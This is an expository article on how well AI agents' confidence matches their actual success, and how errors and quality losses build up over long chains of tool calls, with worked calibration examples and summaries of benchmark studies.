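# Calibration of quality judgements in multi-step, tool-using AI agents

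## What is a calibrated judgement, and what is known from single questions?

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a language model that attaches a probability to its own work or to another model's. Most of what researchers know about calibration in language models comes from single questions, where a model gives one answer and someone checks it. Language models now also work as agents, which pursue a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and reading the results. An agent may take dozens of actions before there is anything to check.

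Suppose an agent has to repair a function that crashes on 29 February. It searches the code, opens a file, changes four lines and runs the existing tests. One test fails, so it edits again, reruns the tests and submits. Each request to an outside program, such as a search or a test run, is a tool call. An action and its result make up a step. The whole attempt, from instruction to submission, is a run, and its full record is the trajectory. Afterwards, a set of tests that the agent never saw either passes or fails, and that result is the run's outcome label.

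Quality judgements can be made at several points. Just after the first edit, the agent might give a 90% probability that those four lines are correct (a step confidence) and a 60% probability that the whole repair will pass in the end (a success forecast). Once the agent has submitted, a judge, meaning a second model or a person who did not produce the work, can rate the patch or the whole trajectory. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, collected success forecasts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They allowed up to 70 tool calls per task and asked after every call how likely the model was to succeed in the end. A single run can therefore produce dozens of forecasts but only one outcome label.

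### Ten forecasts and three measures

Write $Y=1$ for a success, $Y=0$ for a failure, and $c$ for the stated probability of success. The forecaster is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that it uses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is a property of a population of forecasts. A single forecast of 70% followed by a failure is no evidence of bad calibration.

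Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is a score's ability to rank successes above failures, regardless of how high or low the scores are. A forecaster who gives 30% to every success and 20% to every failure discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

The table holds ten invented runs of the repair agent, with a forecast at submission and the outcome.

| Run | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
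|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| E | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| F | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| G | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| H | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| I | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| J | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

Six of the ten runs succeed, so the base rate is 0.6. The mean forecast is 0.7, so the signed gap is +0.1. A positive gap means the agent is overconfident on average.

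**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the $N$ forecasts into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and success rate, weighting each bin by its size $n_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{success\ rate}_m-\mathrm{mean\ confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

With one bin for each of the three values, the runs at 0.9 succeed 75% of the time (a gap of 0.15), those at 0.7 succeed 50% of the time (0.20), and those at 0.3 also succeed 50% of the time (0.20, in the other direction). The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.18. This is larger than the signed gap because, in the signed gap, underconfidence at 0.3 partly cancels overconfidence at 0.7 and 0.9. The ECE also depends on the bins. If the runs at 0.3 and 0.7 share one bin, it drops to 0.10, although no forecast has changed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty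 Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that such choices can reverse the ranking of competing methods.

**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table adds up to 2.58, so the Brier score is 0.258, where lower is better. A forecaster minimises its expected Brier score only by reporting the probability it actually holds, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

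**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 11 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the failure has the higher forecast in 5, which gives (11 + 4)/24 = 0.625. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination. Subtracting 0.1 from every forecast would change the ECE and the Brier score but not the AUROC.

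A rule that outputs 0.6 for every run is perfectly calibrated here, with an ECE of zero, and its Brier score of 0.24 is better than the agent's. But its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help a reviewer who has time to reread four patches choose which four.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score shows what has happened. Let $k$ run over the distinct forecast values, let $\bar y_k$ be the success rate among the $n_k$ runs with forecast $c_k$, and let $\bar y$ be the base rate. Then

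$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the penalty for forecasts that differ from the observed success rates. Resolution is the credit for sorting runs into groups with different success rates. The last term depends only on the tasks and on how often the agent succeeds. For the agent the sum is 0.033 − 0.015 + 0.240 = 0.258, and for the constant rule it is 0 − 0 + 0.240 = 0.240. The agent's forecasts therefore carry some information, but the reliability penalty is larger than the credit for resolution. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.75 and both other values as 0.5 would remove the penalty and lower the score to 0.225, below that of the constant rule. Ten runs are far too few to learn such a correction from,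 so this example only illustrates the arithmetic. Relabelling cannot improve the constant rule, because it gives every run the same forecast, which already matches the overall success rate.

Constant forecasts occur in practice. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 worked step by step through school mathematics problems and stated its confidence. It answered 93.6% correctly and gave 100% confidence every time. The ECE of 0.064 looks excellent, but the stated confidence gave no way to tell wrong answers from right ones.

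### Where the probability comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one, and researchers call the reply verbalised confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared prompts that ask for the answer and its probability together, ask for the probability in a second turn, ask for several guesses with a probability for each, or offer phrases such as "almost certain". They converted the phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people. Verbalised confidence works with any model that produces text and adds almost no computation, but the figure need not reflect the process that produced the answer.

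Token probabilities come from inside the model. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, given the question and the tokens already in place. If an answer has $T$ tokens with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_T$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_T$$

The product of an answer's $T$ token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root. A more serious problem is that the product measures how likely a particular wording is. "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability of the same answer, and a fluent falsehood can consist entirely of likely words. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it was (A) true or (B)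 false, and measuring the probability the model assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True).

A third source is agreement among samples. The researcher puts the same question to the model $M$ times, with some randomness in the generation, and takes as confidence the share of samples that match the chosen answer:

$$C=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\hat y_i=\tilde y\}$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the chosen answer and $\hat y_i$ is the $i$-th sample. Five samples take five times as much compute as one. Somebody also has to decide which answers count as the same if they are longer than a number or a name.

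*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that these trade-offs become obstacles once the model is an agent. Providers of the strongest models do not always release token probabilities, and repeating a run of many steps is very expensive. Verbalised confidence is therefore the practical default, although it is the source with the least theory behind it.

*CALIBER* (2026) separates the confidence a reasoning model gives before it starts thinking from the confidence it gives afterwards. The first is about whether the model can solve the question at all, and the second is about whether the particular answer it produced is correct. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts should give 50% beforehand, but might reasonably give 95% or 5% after seeing how an attempt went.

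### What single questions showed up to 2023

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. But both accuracy and calibration fell when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

The models did worse at rating their own free-form answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and hovered near 50%. With examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers with P(True) above one half were right far more often than answers in general. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models could sort smaller models' answers into right and wrong more easily than their own, which may be because a model's own answers lie close to the limit of what it can distinguish. They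 also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. With training on trivia alone, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.687 on writing Python functions, but only 0.606 on a word-completion task, where it gave uniformly low probabilities. The predictor could therefore rank questions on some new tasks, but it was often poorly calibrated on them.

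An especially influential short experiment in the same paper examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, or preference training. Most commercial models go through this training, which teaches them to produce answers that people rate highly. Afterwards the token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature setting to 2.5, which flattens the distribution over tokens, largely corrected them on three tests. This suggests that the training had mostly distorted the level of confidence and left much of the information in the probabilities intact, though the researchers cautioned that heavier training might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

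Tian and colleagues then tested whether preference-trained models are better calibrated when they state their confidence in the response. They compared this verbalised confidence with each model's own answer probabilities, estimated from ten samples. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the ECE was 0.140 with the sampled probabilities, 0.068 with a single verbalised guess and 0.050 when the prompt asked for two guesses. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the ECE was much higher, at 0.451 for sampled probabilities and 0.203 for the best numerical prompt. Verbalised confidence was therefore better calibrated, but still unreliable where the model was prone to repeat a common error.

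Xiong and colleagues reported worse results. Across eight sets of questions, five models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Average ECE fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, but average AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.63. Better prompts lowered ECE, partly because accuracy rose closer to the stated confidence, which did not change. Using agreement among samples improved discrimination more. With five samples from GPT-3.5, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on school mathematics, but only from 0.52 to 0.66 on professional law.

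Differences in tasks and measures explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers over whether stated confidence or sample agreement is the better signal. Tian and colleagues used factual questions, where the two signals ranked answers about equally well and stated confidence was closer to actual accuracy. Xiong and colleagues saw the largest gain from sampling in arithmetic, probably because calculation errors vary between samples, whereas a false belief about a fact produces the same wrong answer every time.

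### What changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, trying alternatives, checking results and backtracking. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary models built on the same foundations and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. The comparisons with nearly equal accuracy are the most informative, because more right answers cannot explain the better calibration. On trivia, one reasoning model scored 72.7% and its ordinary counterpart 71.8%, but the reasoning model's ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary model. AUROC differed much less, at 0.782 and 0.769. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers into the top two confidence bands, while the reasoning model spread its answers more widely. When Yoon and colleagues removed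 the exploring and backtracking from the working, calibration got worse.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found a less uniform benefit. On competition mathematics, training a 32-billion-parameter model on long worked solutions cut its ECE from 0.752 to 0.240, while accuracy rose from 10% to 66%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 85% before the training and 90% after it, so the ECE fell because accuracy rose. Discrimination also improved, from an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.81. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure factual questions on which both versions scored below 8%, the ECE rose from 0.623 to 0.702. Over two factual tests, the number of questions that the model declined to answer fell from 2,492 to 76. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did not show this loss of calibration. Its ECE on SimpleQA was lower than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary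 model from the same company.

Difficulty explains part of the contrast between the two papers, since ordinary trivia is far easier for these models than SimpleQA. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of difficulty directly in a preregistered analysis of 11 models. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a hard-easy effect long familiar from research on people. To vary only difficulty, they asked models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current minimum age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability. On average, the models stated a 34.2% probability of being within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% probability of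 being within 20 years, when it was 92.0%.

Confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it is risky to assume that a gap between them measured on one set of tasks will hold on another. A model may look well calibrated on a set of medium difficulty because of the choice of set. Reasoning models were much less prone to this effect. Their average ECE on the lifespan task was 0.037, against 0.150 for the other models, though both groups scored nearly the same on the task itself.

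*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of models from early 2026. It tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Within the GPT-5 family, the score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, so more reasoning helped up to a point.

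Accurate models can easily beat the published baseline of 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 82.7% would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 is still better, so its confidence did help to tell right answers from wrong ones, but its margin over the constant forecast is 0.040, compared with 0.085 over the published baseline. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question they used. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that every strong model is overconfident on every short question.

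Most evidence of this kind comes from outside the companies that build the models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report included results on dozens of tests, but none included calibration.

### What these findings take for granted

In a single-question study, the model receives all its input at once, answers, and states a probability. Oh and colleagues call this a static system. They describe an agent's run as alternating between actions, which the model chooses, and observations, which come from a user or a tool. The uncertainty of the run includes a term for each. Question answering is the special case with one action and no observation after it. Most existing methods measure only the uncertainty of that answer and leave out uncertainty about what the question meant.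 In the leap-year repair, by contrast, the test runner supplies new evidence halfway through, and a good forecast should change in response.

The studies also need a correctness label for every output that receives a probability. Trivia and mathematics questions provide one because each has a unique or nearly unique right answer, which is why Xiong and colleagues used only such questions. Hidden tests provide a label for the repaired function, but most individual steps in the repair have none. Opening the wrong file may be a mistake or a sensible way of ruling something out, and Lin and colleagues note that whether a step achieved its local goal can depend on what happens later in the run.

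Finally, the examples should be roughly independent, so that a thousand trivia questions provide about a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Forecasts within a run are not independent. If Barkan and colleagues' 500 tasks each used all 70 tool calls, they would yield 35,000 forecasts but only 500 outcomes, because all the forecasts in a run are about the same outcome. The steps also depend on one another. For example, an agent that misreads the bug report at its third step will write the patch, choose the tests and state its confidence based on that misreading.

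## How do errors build up over a chain of tool calls?

One early misreading can sink a run even if every later step is competent. The simplest model of such failures treats every step as a toss of the same biased coin. Each step succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single failed step ruins the run. A run of $T$ steps then succeeds only if all $T$ tosses come out right:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=p^T$$

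With $p=0.99$, about 90% of runs survive 10 steps, 61% survive 50 and 37% survive 100. To find the length $H$ at which a share $s$ of runs still succeeds, set $p^H=s$ and take logarithms:

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s=0.5$, this horizon is about 69 steps at $p=0.99$ and 693 steps at $p=0.999$. Raising $p$ by 0.9 percentage points makes the horizon about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

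They do not expect real models to meet the assumptions behind the formula, which are that accuracy stays the same throughout, that steps are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. The formula also treats every step as essential. If we keep only the assumption that a failed step can't be repaired, an exact version remains. Let the hazard $\lambda_t$ be the probability that step $t$ fails, given that all earlier steps succeeded. Then, as Lin and colleagues write it,

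$$\Pr(\text{success})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

The steps may depend on one another here, because each factor is already conditional on there being no earlier errors. The probability that a real run stays error-free then decays like $p^T$ only if the hazard stays constant.

### Step accuracy falls when a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without written reasoning.

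All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Simply carrying over a wrong total cannot explain this fall, because the researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

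Long inputs are known to make models less accurate, so the growing length of the history might explain the whole drop in accuracy. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, which is the effect of length, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. They call the effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Increasing model size reduced only the effect of length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but still got worse when the history contained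 errors.

Reasoning models were an exception in this experiment. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. But the test covered only Qwen3 models, and the cause of the result is uncertain. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern. The set-up also deletes the working from earlier turns, which may help the model approach each turn afresh. Earlier errors still affected ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, and telling models to recheck their totals did not reliably help. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, but the task was a running sum, which needs only the latest total. An agent repairing code may need something it read forty steps earlier.

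Thinking also let models complete more steps in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, while DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, reached no more than six. If GPT-5 were equally accurate at every step, its result would mean about one error in 9,750 additions.

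The evidence is weaker for more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). Nobody manipulated the histories in these runs, so a repeated mistake may simply mean that the agent never knew how to do that part of the task.

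### Do all steps carry the same risk?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that $p^T$ averages over very unequal places. Their argument concerns tokens. In the studies they draw on, only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and grammar and the surrounding text largely determine the rest. If $k$ of $n$ tokens are decisive, they propose

$$\Pr(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

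where $e_{\text{key}}$ is the error rate at decisive tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$ the much lower rate elsewhere.

If the same idea holds for an agent's steps, it makes a large difference to the success rate. Suppose a run of 100 steps contains five decisive ones, each with a 10% chance of error, and the other 95 are practically safe. The run succeeds with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, compared with 37% if every step had a 99% chance of success. With the same five decisive steps, a run of 200 steps also succeeds 59% of the time, compared with $0.99^{200}$, or 13%, if every step had a 99% chance of success.

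For still longer outputs, the result depends on how $k$ grows. If it levels off, so does the success rate. If it grows with the square root of $n$, success declines more slowly than an exponential. If it grows with the logarithm, so that $k=a\ln n$, then

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^{a\ln n}=n^{\,a\ln(1-e_{\text{key}})}$$

which is a power of $n$ with a negative exponent, and slower again. All three cases also require $e_{\text{non}}$ to shrink quickly enough that errors at the ordinary tokens never add up to much. A small but constant rate would bring exponential decay back in the end.

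Arbuzov and colleagues call their model a synthesis. Nobody has measured $k$ and both error rates on one benchmark, and they leave the connection to agents' steps for future work. The running-sum results don't refute their model, because that task is designed so that every addition is decisive. The model is best read as correcting what $T$ should count. An agent that opens forty files and makes three design choices may take only three seriously risky steps rather than forty-three, although it is hard to know beforehand which steps those are.

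### How success falls with task length

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The evaluation organisation METR plots agents' success against this human time and reports the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks.

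The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that the hazard is constant per minute of human time. Success would then halve with each further stretch of the same length, as with a radioactive isotope, and the 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon. Hamilton (2026) tested this on METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

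$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $\kappa=1$, falls as the task goes on if $\kappa<1$, and rises if $\kappa>1$. The estimates of $\kappa$ were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. The table shows the success rates the formula gives for each value of $\kappa$.

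| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | $\kappa=1$ (constant hazard) | $\kappa=0.6$ (typical agent) | $\kappa=0.37$ (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant hazard would predict. The difference is greatest where users need high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes under a constant hazard, but only half a minute under a Weibull curve with $\kappa=0.6$. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic. METR (2026) gives its horizon at success rate $s$ as $h(1/s-1)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness. The log-logistic fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is twenty times as long.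 There are too few data at such high success rates to choose between the two.

These curves can also mislead about what happens inside a run. Suppose half of all tasks allow 99% accuracy per step and the other half only 90%. Average success is 63% at 10 steps, 47% at 20 and 39% at 30. In the first ten steps, 37% of runs fail, followed by 25% of the remaining runs in the next ten and 17% of those still left in the ten after that. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because runs on the hard tasks tend to fail early. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that, under a standard model of varying difficulty, a fitted $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the value within a task. A fit of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within a task.

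Zhao tested models on chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next and every step can be checked. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain, and Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 such pairs eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when 24 more followed. Three further comparisons on new chains gave smaller drops of 10 to 14 percentage points, and a second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 31 points between lengths of 48 and 96.

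The error rate also rose within the longer runs. At a constant rate, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, the chance of completing 48 was on average 50 percentage points lower than that square. So a reasoning model may be unaffected by its earlier mistakes and still have an error rate that rises during a run. Zhao found that most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. An agent doesn't usually receive its whole task as a list at the start, and these models made no tool calls, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiment shows that accuracy measured on short tasks can overstate accuracy on identical steps inside longer ones.

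### A wrong argument that looks right

Tool calls add a way for an error to stay hidden. In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest morning flight from Chicago to San José, Costa Rica, with one checked bag. The agent calls a flight-search tool and enters the destination as SJC, the airport code for San Jose, California, instead of SJO, the code for the Costa Rican airport. Because SJC is a valid code, the tool returns a normal list of flights to "San Jose", with times, fares and baggage rules.

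The agent removes the afternoon flights, adds the baggage fee to each fare, chooses the cheapest and pays. It then reports that it has booked a morning flight to San José with one bag. Every step after the search is correct given what the search returned, and no tool call returned an error, but the result is useless to the user. A mistyped code that matched no airport would have done less harm, because the error message would have prompted the agent to try again.

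Arbuzov and colleagues describe a similar pattern in generated text, where later tokens stay consistent with a wrong decisive token and the result is fluent but false. In the booking, the agent could have caught the mistake by comparing the country of arrival with the request. Correcting it before payment takes one more search, but correcting it afterwards may cost the fare. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, from emailing the wrong person, which is not.

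### Agents often undo an error and fail anyway

If agents notice and repair some of their errors, $p^T$ underestimates their chance of success. If an agent fully repairs each error with probability $r$, the effective accuracy of a step becomes $p+(1-p)r$. With $p=0.99$ and $r=0.6$, the effective accuracy is 0.996, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 67%.

Lin and colleagues measured what happens after a first error in ALFWorld, where an agent moves through a simulated home, handles objects and reads a text description of the result. The agent had at most 50 steps per task. Over the same 134 games, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51% of its 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 32% of its 416 runs. ALFWorld includes a hand-written planner that can work out the remaining actions from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as an error if it made this plan longer, which gave them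 an exact label for every step.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 201 of 512 | 258 of 416 |
| Position of the first error, as a share of the run | 35% | 20% |
| Mean stated confidence in that action | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Remaining plan later returned to its length before the error | 60% | 63% |
| Run succeeded in the end | 10% | 8% |

The first error typically came early, and both models had high confidence in the action when they took it. In about six of ten cases the agent later returned to its earlier position, measured by the length of the remaining plan, yet at most one run in ten went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues conclude that the steps spent undoing the damage used up the budget. When the first error came early, only 3% of Qwen's runs and 6% of Llama's succeeded. Late first errors seemed less harmful, but only 18 Qwen runs and 11 Llama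 runs had one.

Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the step budget, so it can't show how many of these runs would have succeeded with more steps. Task difficulty could also explain the result, since a hard task is likely to produce both an early error and a failure. Success rates ranged from 97% on the easiest type of task to 13.5% on the hardest. The error label also misses some wandering, because an agent can wander without ever making the remaining plan longer. As a result, the published figures imply that about 22% of Qwen's runs without a single labelled error still failed, and 29% of Llama's. Both models are also small by 2026 standards.

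Even so, the result changes which $r$ belongs in the formula, because restoring the earlier position in 60% of cases does not mean that 60% of runs recover fully. With $r=0.1$, which is closer to the share of runs that did, success over 100 steps is 40%, compared with 37% without any repair.

### Quality lost over repeated edits

Much of the work that people hand to agents can be partly wrong. A report with two wrong figures is worse than a correct one but better than one with twenty. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this gradual loss of quality in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, using pairs of edits that cancel out. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category and then, in a new session, merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so they scored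 the result by comparing it with the original, using a separate comparison program for each field. They chained ten such pairs and scored the document after each pair.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

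Each edit took place in a new session without the earlier conversation, so damage could pass from one edit to the next only through the document. Early scores did not reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after twenty. The decline was also slower than exponential. GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 after twenty edits, but would have scored 56 if it had kept losing 5.7% of its remaining score with every pair of edits. In longer chains the loss slowed further but didn't stop, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.7 after 100 edits.

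Single runs lose quality in sudden drops that these averages smooth out. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever one pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points, and such failures accounted for about 80% of all the loss. Between them, edits often did almost no further damage. This supports the view that errors concentrate in a few places, in this case a few whole edits. By the twentieth edit, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had had at least one critical failure. When the strongest models damaged content, they mostly altered it, whereas weaker models deleted it, and an altered figure is harder to notice than a missing page.

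Four GPT models ended 6 points lower on average when they could read and write files and run code than when they had no tools, although the tool set-up was basic. Python code was the exception among the fields, and 17 of 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Models have also improved quickly. The tested version of GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, ended at 14.7.

Extending a file is harder than preserving it. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program from a first specification and then extended their own code as new requirements arrived, three to eight times in all. The benchmark has 36 such problems with 196 scored stages. No agent completed a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. Without the tests carried over from earlier stages, the figure is 28.1%, so at nearly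 half of the stages where the new feature worked, an older one was broken.

Across all models, the share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Orlanski and colleagues did not give agents clean code at the later stages for comparison, so harder requirements may explain part of that fall. They also cite another 2026 benchmark, EvoClaw, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38% as agents built on their own code over 98 milestones.

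Orlanski and colleagues tracked code quality separately from the tests. Their erosion score is the share of a program's complexity in functions with many branches, and their verbosity score is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Erosion rose in only 53% of 473 human-written Python projects. The increase per recorded change was also a fifth as large in those projects, though a typical human commit is probably smaller than a whole new feature.

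Instructions to avoid bloated code made the agents' code cleaner at the start but mostly did not slow its decline in quality. For GPT-5.5, the instructions cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A forecast that the tests will pass may therefore be perfectly calibrated without showing that the code is becoming harder to change.

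## If every step is well calibrated, is the whole task?

No. Even if an agent's confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated, the product of those confidences can be much higher or lower than the probability that the whole run succeeds.

Let $Y_t=1$ if step $t$ succeeds and $Y_t=0$ if it fails, and let $c_t$ be the confidence stated for that step. Step confidences are calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y_t=1\mid c_t=p)=p$$

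for every value $p$ in use. At the level of the run, let $Y$ be the outcome label and $\hat R_t$ the success forecast at checkpoint $t$, a point at which someone records a forecast. These forecasts are calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid \hat R_t=r)=r$$

for every value $r$ and for each checkpoint separately, among the runs that get that far. Lin and colleagues, who give both definitions, require calibration at each checkpoint because excess caution early in a run could otherwise cancel excess confidence later.

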